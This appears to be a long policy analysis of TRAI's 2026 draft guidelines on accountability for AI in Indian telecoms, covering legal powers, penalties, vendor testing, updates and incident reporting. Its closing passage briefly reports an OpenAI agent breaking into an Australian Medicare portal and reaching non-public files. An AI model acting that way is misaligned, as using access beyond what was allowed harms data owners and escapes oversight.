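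The hardest case is an operator that has done everything reasonable, and neither outage is an example. Optus gave wrong instructions in 2025, and in 2023 it had left its routers on default settings. Such lapses may be common, since an investigator who looks closely enough at a large failure will often find something the operator could have done better. In the Kolkata example, a strict reviewer could say that the operator should have tested the model on the previous year's festival traffic. Blameless operators may therefore be unfairly held accountable less often than the objection suggests, though hindsight also makes it easy to demand tests that nobody would have thought of beforehand.

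### What operators have said

By early December 2026, the deadline for comments had passed, but no operator, industry body or vendor appeared to have published its response to the draft. Their earlier positions give some idea of where they might object.

In its 2022 submission, Reliance Jio said the risks of AI in telecoms were minimal under the existing licensing system. It wanted any principles to be aimed at developers of high-risk AI. TRAI's draft would instead place duties on the companies that use AI, even when the system is low-risk.

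Jio's point about existing rules has some merit. TRAI's 2024 quality-of-service regulations already require operators to report outages that affect a whole district for more than four hours, whatever the cause. If an AI system caused such an outage, the new rule would mainly add questions about the AI to a report the operator already had to make. The rule would change much more for failures that outage reports don't cover because the network keeps running, such as a fraud filter that wrongly blocks customers or a chatbot that gives false information about refunds.

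COAI, the operators' association, wrote in 2022 that it was "premature to prescribe or enact legislation" on AI because doing so could stifle innovation. It accepted that policy should promote reliable and responsible AI, and expected a framework of principles to follow later. That position is compatible with a general principle of accountability, but not obviously with requiring a designated officer to approve every system.

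COAI's director general, S P Kochhar, sounded more positive at an event before the draft came out. He said that accountability, privacy and bias were moving to "centre stage", according to BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns*, and praised TRAI's "consultative and principle-based approach". The draft that followed goes well beyond principles. Baburajan expects that operators could need to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and staff training if TRAI adopts the draft.

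Operators may also disagree with one another. Jio and its parent group develop much of their own technology, so the duties for developers that Jio suggested in 2022 could also apply to Jio. An operator that buys most of its AI would gain more from asking TRAI or the government to put some of the duties on vendors.

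## How far the guidelines could bind and penalise operators

If TRAI issues the final text only as guidelines, it will probably have no power to fine an operator that ignores them. TRAI has binding powers and the government has stronger ones, but either would have to issue a different kind of legal document to use them.

### What the draft claims to be

The draft has the word "guidelines" in its title, and the official statement, as IANS reports it, cites no section of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act of 1997, which created the regulator. The press accounts mention no fine or other sanction. Finishing the consultation will not by itself give the guidelines legal force.

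TRAI's guidelines could have the force of law, despite their name, if the final text relied on one of TRAI's binding powers and stayed within it. In *ICICI Bank v Official Liquidator of APS Star Industries* (2010), the Supreme Court treated Reserve Bank of India guidelines as having that force because the Reserve Bank had issued them under its statutory powers.

The national AI guidelines give TRAI no extra power. Sectoral regulators remain responsible for enforcement "within their legal mandate", according to a December release from the Press Information Bureau (2025), and TRAI's mandate still comes from the 1997 Act.

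Voluntary guidelines could still put pressure on operators. After a serious outage, TRAI could ask publicly why an operator had not tested the AI system involved, and a tribunal might treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful operator does. Large operators would probably follow most of the text because they deal with TRAI constantly. A small broadband company that seldom hears from the regulator has less reason to spend money on compliance.

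### TRAI's powers under the 1997 Act

TRAI can make recommendations to the government under section 11(1)(a), including on licence conditions and the type of equipment operators should use. The government does not have to act on them, and it did not act on TRAI's 2023 proposals on AI. In its letter to the ministry with those proposals, TRAI argued that a framework for telecoms could not be "treated in isolation" from other sectors, an argument that operators opposing telecom-only rules can now cite.

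Sections 12(4) and 13 let TRAI issue binding directions to service providers, but only on the matters in section 11(1)(b), which include compliance with licence terms, interconnection between networks and quality of service. TRAI has already used a direction to regulate AI. In June 2023 it told mobile operators to deploy AI systems that detect spam, but that order supported existing spam regulations. TRAI would find it harder to connect a requirement for a board-approved policy on low-risk billing software to any of the matters in that section.

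The penalties for ignoring a direction are very small for a large operator. Section 29 of the TRAI Act sets a maximum fine of ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees) for a first offence and ₹2 lakh for a later one, plus up to ₹2 lakh a day while the breach continues. Airtel's group revenue in 2024–25 was about ₹1.73 lakh crore (1.73 trillion rupees), or roughly ₹1 lakh every two seconds. TRAI cannot impose these fines itself and has to take a complaint to a criminal court. In 2016 it asked the government for power to impose penalties of up to ₹10 crore. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 amends several sections of the TRAI Act, but not section 29.

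TRAI has wider powers when it makes regulations. Section 36 of the TRAI Act 1997 lets it make regulations to carry out the Act's purposes, and the Supreme Court read that power broadly in *BSNL v TRAI* (2013). TRAI uses regulations to set "financial disincentives", which it charges operators directly for missing a standard. Its 2024 quality-of-service regulations set these on a scale from ₹1 lakh to ₹10 lakh. The Act does not expressly mention such charges, so an operator facing a large one would have reason to challenge it.

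TRAI's 2026 draft on AI spam filters would amend existing regulations, according to Board Stewardship's *Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Proposes Amendment To Spam Call Rules*. If TRAI adopts both this draft and the October 2026 draft guidelines as written, operators will have binding duties for their spam filters but only guidelines for the AI that runs their networks.

The companies the draft covers also differ from those TRAI can direct. TRAI issues directions to "service providers", which the 1997 Act defines largely by reference to licences under the Telegraph Act of 1885. The 2023 Act's updated definition covers only authorised entities "providing telecommunication services". A company that runs infrastructure and serves no users could therefore be subject to the guidelines but not to TRAI's directions.

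### Licences and authorisations

The government can impose much larger penalties because operators need its permission to do business. In October 2016 TRAI recommended penalties totalling ₹3,050 crore against Airtel, Vodafone and Idea, then separate companies, for failing to give the newly launched Jio enough connections to their networks. It calculated the total at ₹50 crore for each service area under their licences. The ministry did not demand the money until 2021, and the operators challenged the demand before the telecom tribunal.

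The 2023 Act replaces licences with "authorisations", whose conditions the government sets by rules. The Department of Telecommunications (2026) brought the basic authorisation power, section 3(1), into force on 23 June. It also brought in section 3(6), which lets a company with an older licence either keep its existing terms until the licence expires or move to the new system.

Under section 32, a government officer could penalise breaches of an authorisation. The Act's Second Schedule sets maximum penalties of ₹1 lakh for a minor breach, ₹10 lakh for a moderate one, ₹1 crore for a major one and ₹5 crore for a severe one. The government can raise the ceiling to ₹10 crore by notification. The officer could also recommend that the government suspend or revoke the authorisation, which would worry an operator far more than a fine.

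However, on 24 June 2026, India Code's *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2023), the government's official text, did not list section 32 or the rest of the penalty chapter as in force. Simpliance's *Multiple notifications under the Telecommunications Act, 2023* (2026) records further government action under the Act in August but does not describe it, so these provisions may since have come into force.

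| Instrument | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | None cited in press accounts | Nobody, unless they rest on a binding power | None reported | Draft only |
| Recommendation | TRAI Act, s. 11(1)(a) | Nobody | None | Yes |
| Direction | TRAI Act, ss. 12(4) and 13 | Service providers, on listed matters | ₹1–2 lakh, plus up to ₹2 lakh a day | Yes |
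| Regulation | TRAI Act, s. 36 | Service providers | Set in the regulation; ₹1–10 lakh for quality of service | Yes |
| Condition of an older licence | Telegraph Act and the licence | The licence holder | ₹50 crore per service area in the 2016 case | Yes |
| Condition of a new authorisation | 2023 Act, ss. 3(1) and 32 | The authorised entity | Up to ₹5 crore; suspension or revocation | Power to authorise, yes; penalties, not on 24 June 2026 |

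If the penalty chapter comes into force, it would suit AI incidents fairly well. The officer would have to consider how many people a breach affected, whether it was negligent and what the operator did to avoid the loss. An operator that reported a breach before the government began a case could offer a "voluntary undertaking" to put things right, which would bar penalty proceedings if the officer accepted it. That would give operators a reason to report AI failures promptly, which the guidelines alone do not give them.

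### Why TRAI's reach stops at the operator

A company that sells software to Airtel is not a service provider under the 1997 Act, so TRAI cannot send it a direction or charge it a financial disincentive. TRAI can only order Airtel to fix the problem, and Airtel then has to rely on its contract with the vendor. Some vendors also hold telecom licences. Tata Communications, for example, sells cloud services and runs a network. Its licence makes it answerable for its own network and services, but probably not for software it sells to another operator.

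An equipment maker contracted to run part of Vodafone Idea's network probably does not need its own authorisation under the 2023 Act. The Act requires one from anyone who intends to "establish, operate, maintain or expand" a telecom network, which could be read to include such a vendor. On that reading, the government could attach AI conditions to the vendor's authorisation. But the Act's chapter on access to land expressly includes contractors and agents "working for" an authorised entity, which suggests that Parliament expected contractors to work under the operator's permission rather than obtain their own.

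The government has better ways to reach vendors. Under section 19 of the 2023 Act, it can set standards for the manufacture, import and sale of telecom equipment, defined to include "software and intelligence integral to" that equipment. This would easily cover a model that controls a base station's radio, but not a customer service chatbot on a cloud provider's servers, because the network works without the chatbot.

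Section 21 is stronger but narrower. It lets the government require operators to buy only from trusted sources, or ban equipment from particular countries or companies, on grounds such as national security. Anyone who wilfully breaks such a measure faces up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₹2 crore, or both. Both sections are in force, and the Act also covers conduct abroad that involves a network in India, so foreign vendors are not exempt. But ordinary mistakes, such as a fraud model blocking honest customers, have little to do with national security.

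Another offence covers "whoever causes damage" to a telecom network, with compensation and a fine of up to ₹50 lakh. A prosecutor could try to apply it to a vendor whose faulty update put a network out of service. But the offence seems to have been written for cut cables and vandalised towers, and a court might not accept that a bad software setting is damage. A criminal court, not TRAI, would decide. Other bodies can also act against some vendors under data protection and consumer law.

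### The dropped-calls judgment

TRAI has already lost a major case over making operators pay for failures they did not cause. From 1 January 2016, an amendment to its consumer protection regulations required a mobile operator to credit the caller one rupee for each call that dropped on its network, up to three a day. The operators challenged the rule and lost in the Delhi High Court that February, but the Supreme Court ruled in their favour on 11 May 2016 in *Cellular Operators Association of India v TRAI*.

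The court objected mainly that the rule penalised operators regardless of fault. TRAI itself attributed more than a third of dropped calls to causes on the customer's side, but operators had to pay for those calls too. Operators also argued that they could not always get permission to build the towers they needed.

The rule was also hard to reconcile with TRAI's existing standard, which allowed an average of 2% of calls to drop. An operator that carried 500 million calls a day and dropped 1% of them would meet the standard but could still owe customers up to ₹50 lakh a day. The judges saw no reason to penalise a company that had met the regulator's own target.

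TRAI defended the rule as a modest measure for consumers, but the court held that protecting consumers did not justify an arbitrary burden on operators. It also criticised TRAI for not properly answering the operators' objections, since the 1997 Act requires the regulator to be transparent. It struck down the whole amendment because it exceeded TRAI's powers and violated the constitutional rights to equality and to carry on a business.

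### Would a penalty for a vendor's AI fail the same test?

An operator has a good argument that a penalty regardless of fault would have the same flaw as TRAI's call-drop rule, which made operators pay for each dropped call even if they met the 2% standard. Suppose TRAI charged ₹10 lakh for every serious AI incident, whatever the cause, and a cloud company's overnight model change made an operator's fraud filter cut off thousands of honest customers. The operator would have to pay even if it had carried out every assessment in the guidelines and restored service within an hour.

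TRAI would answer that an operator chooses its vendor and its fraud filter, and can refuse a contract that lets the vendor change the filter without notice, whereas it can't choose where a caller walks during a conversation. The operator also profits from the arrangement. If hiring a contractor were enough to escape a penalty, an operator could avoid responsibility for almost any part of its network by outsourcing it.

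In *SEBI v Shriram Mutual Fund* (2006), the Supreme Court also held that a firm that breaks a securities regulation is liable to a penalty whether or not it meant to. The ruling gives TRAI only limited support, because Parliament had expressly provided for those penalties and the fund had broken a clear rule that it was able to follow. An operator does not have the same ability to follow a rule that its AI must never fail.

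The argument from choice is good, but it is weaker for radio equipment and the hidden AI in a managed service, where operators have much less choice than they do over a chatbot. A court would probably ask what the operator could have done about the particular failure, but a flat charge for every incident would be the same whatever the answer.

TRAI's 2024 quality-of-service regulations offer one possible way to avoid the problem. They again require operators to compensate customers, this time for outages that affect a whole district for more than 24 hours, but make an exception for natural disasters. An AI rule could similarly set a high threshold and exempt operators that had taken proper care.

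A penalty for skipping an assessment or hiding an incident would very likely survive a legal challenge, because the operator controls both. A penalty for a bad outcome would probably survive too if it allowed a defence of reasonable care. A fixed charge for every vendor failure, with no defence, would quite likely be struck down.

### Three routes to an enforceable rule

TRAI could turn the main duties into a regulation under section 36, which is probably the quickest route because it needs no government decision. TRAI would have to connect each duty to its functions under the 1997 Act, which is easy for AI that affects calls and data but harder for internal software. It would also have to consult on the text and answer the main objections, including the one about fault. The final version would go into the official gazette and before Parliament. The weakness of this route is its small penalties,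 since ₹10 lakh is about 18 seconds of revenue for Airtel.

The government could instead make accountability for AI a condition of operating. TRAI would recommend the wording, and the ministry would publish a draft before writing it into the rules for new authorisations. The ministry would also have to amend the older licences, because their holders may keep their existing terms. Such a condition would be harder to challenge than a TRAI regulation, because the Supreme Court held in a 2011 dispute over licence fees that operators that had accepted a licence could not later challenge its terms. For new authorisations, the government would also have to bring the penalty chapter into force, if it has not already done so. This route offers the strongest sanctions, but the ministry has been slow to act on TRAI's earlier advice on AI.

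The third route, technical standards and security rules, is the only one that would reach vendors directly. The government could use section 19 to require makers of network equipment to test the AI inside it before sale, and section 22 to make operators protect their networks against attacks on AI systems. Both powers are in force, but the general penalties for breaking these rules are in the same chapter that was not in force in June. Someone would also first have to write a workable test for a model whose behaviour changes with each update. The equipment standards would mostly not cover chatbots and other software outside the network, so operators would remain the only companies answerable to TRAI for them.

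## Choosing, testing and approving AI before it is used

Under the draft, an operator would have to classify, test and approve an AI system before using it. The operator has the most bargaining power at this stage, because the vendor still wants the sale. Suppose an operator is choosing a traffic management system for a network of 100,000 cells (the small areas that individual antennas serve). The vendor's product predicts demand and shifts load between neighbouring cells every few minutes, without waiting for an engineer.

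### Choosing the risk tier

The operator would first classify the system as high, medium or low risk. EconoTimes reports that the operator would weigh the system's importance to networks and services, its financial and operational outcomes, and its potential effects on consumers. The traffic system is probably high risk, because a bad decision could stop calls across a district, including calls for an ambulance.

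TRAI's 2023 recommendations might have treated a traffic system differently, because they reserved binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. The vendor could have argued that its system fell outside that group because it makes no decisions about particular people. In the 2026 draft, importance to the network is a separate criterion.

Systems that score high on one criterion and low on another are harder to classify. For example, a fraud filter can cut off a customer's only phone without disrupting the network. Press accounts give no weights for the criteria, and an operator that averaged the scores could rate this filter medium risk. Using the highest score to set the tier would be safer.

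Kumar suggests that a chatbot handling routine queries may fall into a lower tier. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only explains tariffs, but the same product becomes riskier once it can cancel a SIM card. The operator should therefore classify each use of a product rather than simply accept the vendor's tier. Operators would also have a reason to choose a low tier for their own systems if a high one means more work.

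### The three assessments

The draft calls for validation, conformity and impact assessments, but press accounts do not define them. The explanations here use the ordinary meanings of these terms, and TRAI's final text could differ.

**Validation** tests whether a system does its job in the conditions where the operator will use it. The operator could first replay old traffic records through the model, then run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and proposes changes that nobody carries out. Neither test changes the network's settings, so the operator also needs a live trial in a small area to see how the network responds as phones move between cells.

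A trial can finish without a serious failure even when the failure rate would be a problem across a whole network. If a system runs in 100 cells for 30 days (3,000 cell-days) without a serious failure, that result rules out only failure rates above about one per 1,000 cell-days, at 95% confidence. At a rate just below that, a network of 100,000 cells would still have almost 100 serious failures a day.

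The calculation also assumes that cells fail independently, but one model can make the same mistake in hundreds of cells at once. The operator can learn little about how the model would perform during Durga Puja from a month of testing without a festival. It would learn more by replaying data from past festivals and cyclones, and by deliberately cutting off some of the model's data to see how it responds.

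The operator can run most of these tests itself if the vendor supplies a test copy. But only the vendor knows whether it trained the model on the traffic records the operator plans to replay, which would make the results overstate the model's performance.

A **conformity assessment** checks a system against written requirements, but press accounts don't name those requirements. They could come from a technical standard, the operator's own AI policy or the purchase contract, so two operators using different lists could reach opposite results for the same product. The operator also depends heavily on the vendor, because it cannot tell from the finished system whether the vendor followed rules about training data or secure development. The European Union's AI Act assigns the conformity assessment of a high-risk system to the company that supplies it, which is a more natural choice.

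**An impact assessment** identifies who could be harmed, how badly, and how many people that includes. It should cover a system that works as intended as well as one that fails. For example, the traffic system might relieve congestion in an office district by shifting load to cells in a poorer neighbourhood next to it. Average speeds would rise, but some customers would get worse service. The operator knows where the hospitals are and which areas have only one usable network. The vendor has to explain the largest change its system can make and what the system does when it stops receiving data.

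### Approval and human oversight

A designated officer would then decide whether the operator may use the system. Press accounts do not specify the officer's rank or qualifications, or whether the officer must be independent of the team that wants the product. If the head of the traffic project could approve the traffic system, this step would add little scrutiny. An officer from outside the network and purchasing teams would be more independent, but would need engineers' help to judge the evidence.

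The officer could also approve the system with conditions, using the test results to set limits that the night shift can apply. For instance, the operator might use it only in Kolkata at first, let it move no more than a tenth of a cell's load at a time, and assess it again after the festival season.

Besides reviewing AI systems yearly, the AI Governance and Safety Committee would identify risks and make sure the operator corrects problems, according to Kumar. A yearly review may suit a stable chatbot, but it is too infrequent for a traffic system that changes every month. It is also unclear whether the committee could withdraw an approval given by the officer. It should have that power, since a system can pass every test and still perform badly months later.

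Kumar adds that employees would have to watch the systems in use and step in when a system makes a wrong decision. Jagran reports that the draft stresses human oversight of all AI systems. For the traffic system, the operator would have to set limits and alarms in advance and decide who may switch it off overnight.

An operator needs to time a drill to answer Lahoti's question about quickly overriding a wrong decision. If engineers need the vendor's help desk to restore the old settings, the operator doesn't really have an override. Engineers also lose practice when software does their work for years, so the drill would have to be repeated.

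### What to ask for before signing

Baburajan expects the framework to influence how operators buy AI, and suggests that they may keep inventories of their AI applications and set up internal approval procedures. No press account describes a list of purchasing conditions in the draft. The requests in the table follow from the reported duties, but an operator could meet those duties in other ways.

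| Request to the vendor | Reported duty behind it | What the operator can do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the training data and known limits | Conformity and impact assessments | Use the system only in conditions it has tested itself |
| Test results on the operator's own traffic | Validation | Run the tests itself, or hire a laboratory |
| Trial beside the existing system | Validation | Start in one small area and keep the old system ready |
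| Override and return to manual control | Human oversight | Limit what the system's login can change |
| Exit plan | Accountability for outcomes | Sign a shorter contract or keep a second supplier |

Vendors will probably resist the request about training data most, because their data may come from other operators under confidentiality agreements and a rival could learn from it. But the operator rarely needs the raw records. A description of what the data covers would be more useful, for example that the vendor trained the model on European cities and one manufacturer's radios, with no traffic from a monsoon. A list of known limits also helps if it is specific enough for an engineer to know when to take over, such as "untested above 90% load" rather than "performance may vary".

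Before a trial begins, the operator and vendor should agree on what counts as success. A traffic system could cut average congestion by 5% while making the worst hundred cells much worse, and a vendor that chose its measure afterwards would report the average. A project team that has spent a year on the purchase may also be reluctant to see it fail.

An exit plan covers what happens if the vendor goes bankrupt, withdraws the product or loses the operator's trust. It would name the data the operator gets back and the time needed to move to another system. It should also settle who keeps a model the vendor has trained on the operator's traffic. An old system is a useful fallback only while someone maintains it, so the operator may have to pay for two systems for several months.

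These requests are useful only if the vendor's answers are accurate. The operator can have the vendor warrant those answers in the contract, and can keep checking them after purchase if it has secured a right to inspect.

### Updates after approval

The draft requires new assessments before each modification, which could become its most demanding rule for systems that vendors update remotely. An operator with 300 AI systems, each updated monthly, would have to assess 3,600 updates a year, or about 14 every working day. No officer could examine that many properly, so whether operators can comply depends largely on how narrowly TRAI defines a modification.

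The rule could also cover systems that operators already use. Press accounts don't say whether operators would have to assess these systems when the guidelines take effect. If each one needs an assessment at its next significant update, operators would probably assess most of the products that vendors actively maintain within a year or two.

**Version freezing** keeps the approved model in place until the operator accepts a new one. It is the simplest way to make sure the network runs the system the officer approved. However, a frozen traffic model gets worse as people move and new buildings go up, and the vendor will eventually stop supporting it. Freezing also delays security fixes if the vendor ships them in the same package as model changes, so the operator should ask for separate packages. With a shared cloud model, the operator may be able to freeze a version only until the host retires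 it.

**Advance notice** is easier for the vendor, because it can send every customer the same description of a coming change. Thirty days might give an operator enough time to test the new version on recorded traffic from a few difficult days. But notice does little for an operator that has no test copy and no right to refuse the change. A small company using a cloud chatbot may know when the change is coming but have no option except to disconnect the chatbot.

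In a **staged release**, the update goes to a few sites first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This can catch faults that appear only in a live network, and it limits the damage while the operator looks for them. It can miss harm that is slow or seasonal. For example, a first stage in quiet suburbs in February will not reveal a problem with festival crowds in October.

An operator has to know everything a vendor can change, as a failure in July 2024 showed. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind on CrowdStrike's main software, but that setting did not apply to the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but this did not help the machines that had already crashed. It later began releasing such files in stages and gave customers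 more control over them. The file was not an AI model, but an operator that freezes only its traffic model could be exposed in the same way if the vendor can still change the model's settings or data.

For the traffic system, the operator should probably freeze the version by default, get notice and a test copy of each new version, and install updates in stages. Urgent repairs need separate treatment, because a full assessment could prolong an outage that the vendor already knows how to fix. The officer could approve an emergency change for a few days and require the assessments afterwards. Returning to the last approved version should need no new assessment.

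None of this works well for a model that retrains every night. The US Food and Drug Administration's December 2024 guidance addresses a similar problem in medical devices. It lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI model in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application every time. TRAI could let the officer approve a retraining process in the same way. Each night's model would replace the previous one only if it passed set tests, and any change outside the plan would need a full assessment.

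### Existing checks on telecom purchases

Operators already have to get trusted-source approval for new network equipment. They submit the vendor and product through an official portal, and the government reviews details such as ownership and where the components come from. This check can keep out suppliers that the government considers a security risk, but it doesn't test performance, so a trusted company can still sell a traffic model that fails during a festival.

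In **mandatory equipment testing**, a recognised laboratory tests a sample of the product for things like electrical safety and interference with other devices. Some products also need security tests. A base station could pass all these tests and still contain a model that distributes traffic badly. The certificate is also a poor guide to a model that changes after the test, and much of the AI that operators buy is software with no equipment to certify.

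The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, runs the equipment testing scheme and writes standards for AI. *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) describes a TEC standard for recording AI failures, which would mainly help after a system is in use. Two other TEC standards, both voluntary, cover fairness and robustness and are more relevant to buying AI.

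The fairness standard, published in 2023, sets out a way to assess the risk of bias, choose measures and thresholds, and then test for differences between groups. It would suit a fraud filter, where the operator could compare how often the filter wrongly blocks customers in different states. It is harder to apply when the operator does not know which group a customer belongs to. The traffic system does not assess individual customers, so the operator would have to compare neighbourhoods instead.

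Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are faulty or its surroundings change. Poor robustness is closer to the main danger with the traffic system. Testers might simulate missing readings, a sudden crowd or false data from an attacker, but a good rating would cover only the conditions they chose. According to Kumar, operators would have to check that an AI system works correctly, gives fair results and functions reliably. TRAI could name the two TEC standards as one accepted way to do part of this, which would also give the conformity assessment some of the written requirements it lacks.

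Britain's telecoms security rules come closer to covering the full purchasing process. Regulations made in 2022 require network providers to identify and reduce risks from their suppliers, including through contract terms. Providers must also keep a written plan, similar to an exit plan, for running the network if a supplier's goods or services are interrupted. A code of practice published the same year adds detailed guidance and a method for assessing a vendor's security.

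British law defines a "security compromise" to include anything that compromises a network's availability or performance. A vendor's faulty traffic model could therefore count even if no attacker was involved. But the 2022 code has no general procedure for testing whether a model is accurate or fair. It also calls for operators to install security patches promptly, so a British operator could not safely rely on freezing a vendor's software for long.

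An operator in India could therefore have a trusted supplier, certified equipment and a good fairness rating without having tested the traffic system on its own network. The draft would fill this gap. But making operators collect the same security evidence again for the AI assessment would be wasteful. If TRAI accepted existing certificates for the points they cover, operators would have more time to test the model.

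### Small operators and start-up vendors

Testing costs depend more on the system than on the number of customers, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a full set of assessments costs ₹20 lakh (2 million rupees) per system. A broadband company with 20,000 customers paying ₹500 a month has annual revenue of ₹12 crore, and assessing five systems would take about 8% of it. An operator with Airtel's group revenue could assess 500 systems for about 0.06% of its revenue. The cost per system is hypothetical, but the gap would be large at any plausible figure.

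The usual reply is that duties would vary by risk tier. If four of the small company's five systems were low risk and needed only a ₹2 lakh check each, its bill would fall from ₹1 crore to ₹28 lakh, a little over 2% of revenue.

However, even low-risk systems would need the officer's approval, and the press has reported no exemption from the assessments for them. The reply will be convincing only if the final text specifies which steps an operator can shorten or skip. A one-page assessment and a test on a few hundred real questions might be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about tariffs.

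Risk tiers alone don't solve the whole problem, because a small operator can have a high-risk system. A model that controls the operator's entire network is vital to it, even if a failure would affect only 20,000 customers. The British code divides providers into three tiers by turnover, with the most detailed expectations for the larger ones. TRAI could consider both risk and size, and let a small operator rely on a shared laboratory or on another operator's test results, adding a short trial of its own.

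A large equipment maker can assign a department to answering operators' questions, but a start-up with fifteen employees might have to stop work on its product to answer them. If four operators each send a different questionnaire, the start-up does much of the same work four times. Operators may then choose the established supplier because its paperwork is easier to approve, which would leave more networks dependent on the same few models.

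A common set of documents would remove much of the repetition, although each operator would still need to test on its own traffic. A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries a new product on a limited scale under relaxed rules, could help with that testing. Digital Watch mentions sandbox guidelines from 2024. A start-up could use a sandbox trial to collect evidence from a live network before asking an operator to approve a full deployment. The operator would still have to check that the trial conditions resembled those on its own network, because a month of good results in a quiet town would be weak evidence of how the product would perform in central Kolkata.

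## Access to vendors' records, audits and incident reports

When a purchased AI system fails, the vendor may hold most of the evidence. In the Kolkata example, the operator can see from its own network that the traffic model moved capacity away from the city centre. It can't see why, because the vendor has the training records that would show that festival nights were missing from the data. The draft would still require the operator to investigate.

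An operator's main way to get a vendor's records is through its contract, since vendors would have no obligations to TRAI. In September, TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, said "auditability" would remain critical as networks became more autonomous, The Pioneer reported. But no press account mentions a clause on audit rights, which let a customer inspect a vendor's records, systems or tests. An operator that wants these rights would have to negotiate them with the vendor.

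### What operators would record

Operators would record and investigate every AI incident but report only those graded critical or high, the top two of four severity grades. They would report in a format and on a timetable that TRAI prescribes, according to Free Press Journal, but TRAI still has to set the deadlines and the severity criteria. Operators may still have time to ask for both, because TRAI's list of consultations marks the draft as open and includes an extension letter for it. Comments had been due by 27 November.

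The duty to investigate every incident could create a lot of work. A chatbot that handles 200,000 conversations a day and gives a wrong answer in one of every 1,000 would make 200 errors a day. The operator could sensibly treat errors with the same cause as one incident and start a new investigation when the rate rises. The final text should allow this, because staff who have to write up 200 misquoted tariffs a day will probably miss an unusual error.

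*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, distinguishes incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. TRAI could adapt these definitions. If an engineer stopped a traffic model from shutting down the only cell serving a hospital, that would be a hazard. Press accounts of TRAI's draft don't mention such near misses. Vendors are often well placed to notice them because they can watch the same product on several networks.

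The operator may also need the vendor's help to grade an incident. Wrongly blocking forty customers might look like a moderate problem until the vendor explains that the same fault will affect every number in a new series. Operators should therefore be able to raise an incident's grade later without TRAI treating the original grade as a breach.

How much TRAI can learn from the incident database depends on who keeps it. Jagran and Free Press Journal both report that the telecom companies would maintain the records. If each company keeps its own database, TRAI will receive only incidents in the two most serious grades, and may never hear about a defect that five operators have each graded as moderate.

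Raju and Ravindran propose a federated system, in which a national database can query local ones. TRAI could use this to search for all incidents involving one version of a vendor's product. Vendors would worry about leaks and about requests under the Right to Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets, but the public interest can override that exemption.

### How soon they would have to report

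India's telecom cyber security rules of 2024 already require an operator to report a security incident to the central government within six hours of becoming aware of it. Within 24 hours, the operator must add details such as the number of users affected, the area and the duration.

An attack that feeds false data to a traffic model would probably count as a security incident under those rules, but the vendor's honest mistake in the Kolkata example probably would not. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene, 2025) argues that Indian law has a gap because its reporting duties concentrate on cyberattacks and data breaches. A biased fraud filter or a model that slowly gets worse can harm customers without an attack or a breach.

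The national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has a similar six-hour rule that also applies to vendors. Its 2022 directions cover companies generally, and their list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. A software company might therefore have to tell CERT-In about an attack on its model within six hours, but have no duty under those directions to tell the operators that use the model.

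The table compares these deadlines with those in two sets of financial-sector rules, the Reserve Bank of India's directions on outsourced IT and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

| Rule | Who reports to whom | First deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAI's draft | Operator to TRAI | Not set | Not set |
| Telecom cyber security rules | Operator to central government | 6 hours | The operator becomes aware |
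| CERT-In directions | Affected company to CERT-In | 6 hours | The company notices or hears of the incident |
| Reserve Bank's directions | Bank to Reserve Bank | 6 hours, for cyber incidents | The vendor detects the incident |
| DORA | Financial company to its regulator | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | The company classifies the incident as major |

When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than how many hours it allows. Suppose a vendor discovers on Monday that an update has damaged its fraud model but doesn't tell the operator until Thursday. If the deadline runs from when the operator becomes aware, the operator can report that afternoon and still be on time, even though the model has been cutting off honest customers for three days. If it runs from when the vendor detects the fault, the operator is already late when it hears from the vendor.

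The second rule gives operators a strong reason to demand fast notice of incidents from their vendors. A large operator could require a warning within two hours, leaving itself four to write the report. But a small operator could break the rule because a cloud provider didn't tell it about an incident, and would have little power to prevent this. TRAI could start the reporting period when the operator learns of the incident and separately require operators to obtain a notice clause from their vendors.

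A short deadline also leaves little time to find the cause. DORA addresses this by requiring reports in stages. A financial company sends a brief first notice, a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one about a month later. An operator might first report only that calls are failing in Kolkata and that engineers have switched off the traffic model. The vendor could explain the training error in time for the final report.

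The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has focused on what reports contain. *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) describes the Centre's draft standard for classifying AI failures, unexpected results and harmful automated decisions. The plan included a central repository, and officials hoped to promote the standard through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

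According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, reports would identify the AI application, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of harm. Neither account mentions a deadline. TRAI could adopt this format, so that operators would not have to describe the same outage in two ways, and add its own timetable. Adding fields for the vendor and the product version would help TRAI match reports from different networks.

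Digital Watch adds that the centre's draft favoured learning from incidents over penalising those who report them. Vendors need some of the same reassurance, because their lawyers may hold back a warning if they expect the customer to treat it as an admission of fault. The contract could provide that a prompt notice is not such an admission, while still letting investigators use the facts in it.

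### The Medicare breach

Notice of an AI incident can come months late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The government did not learn of this until September.

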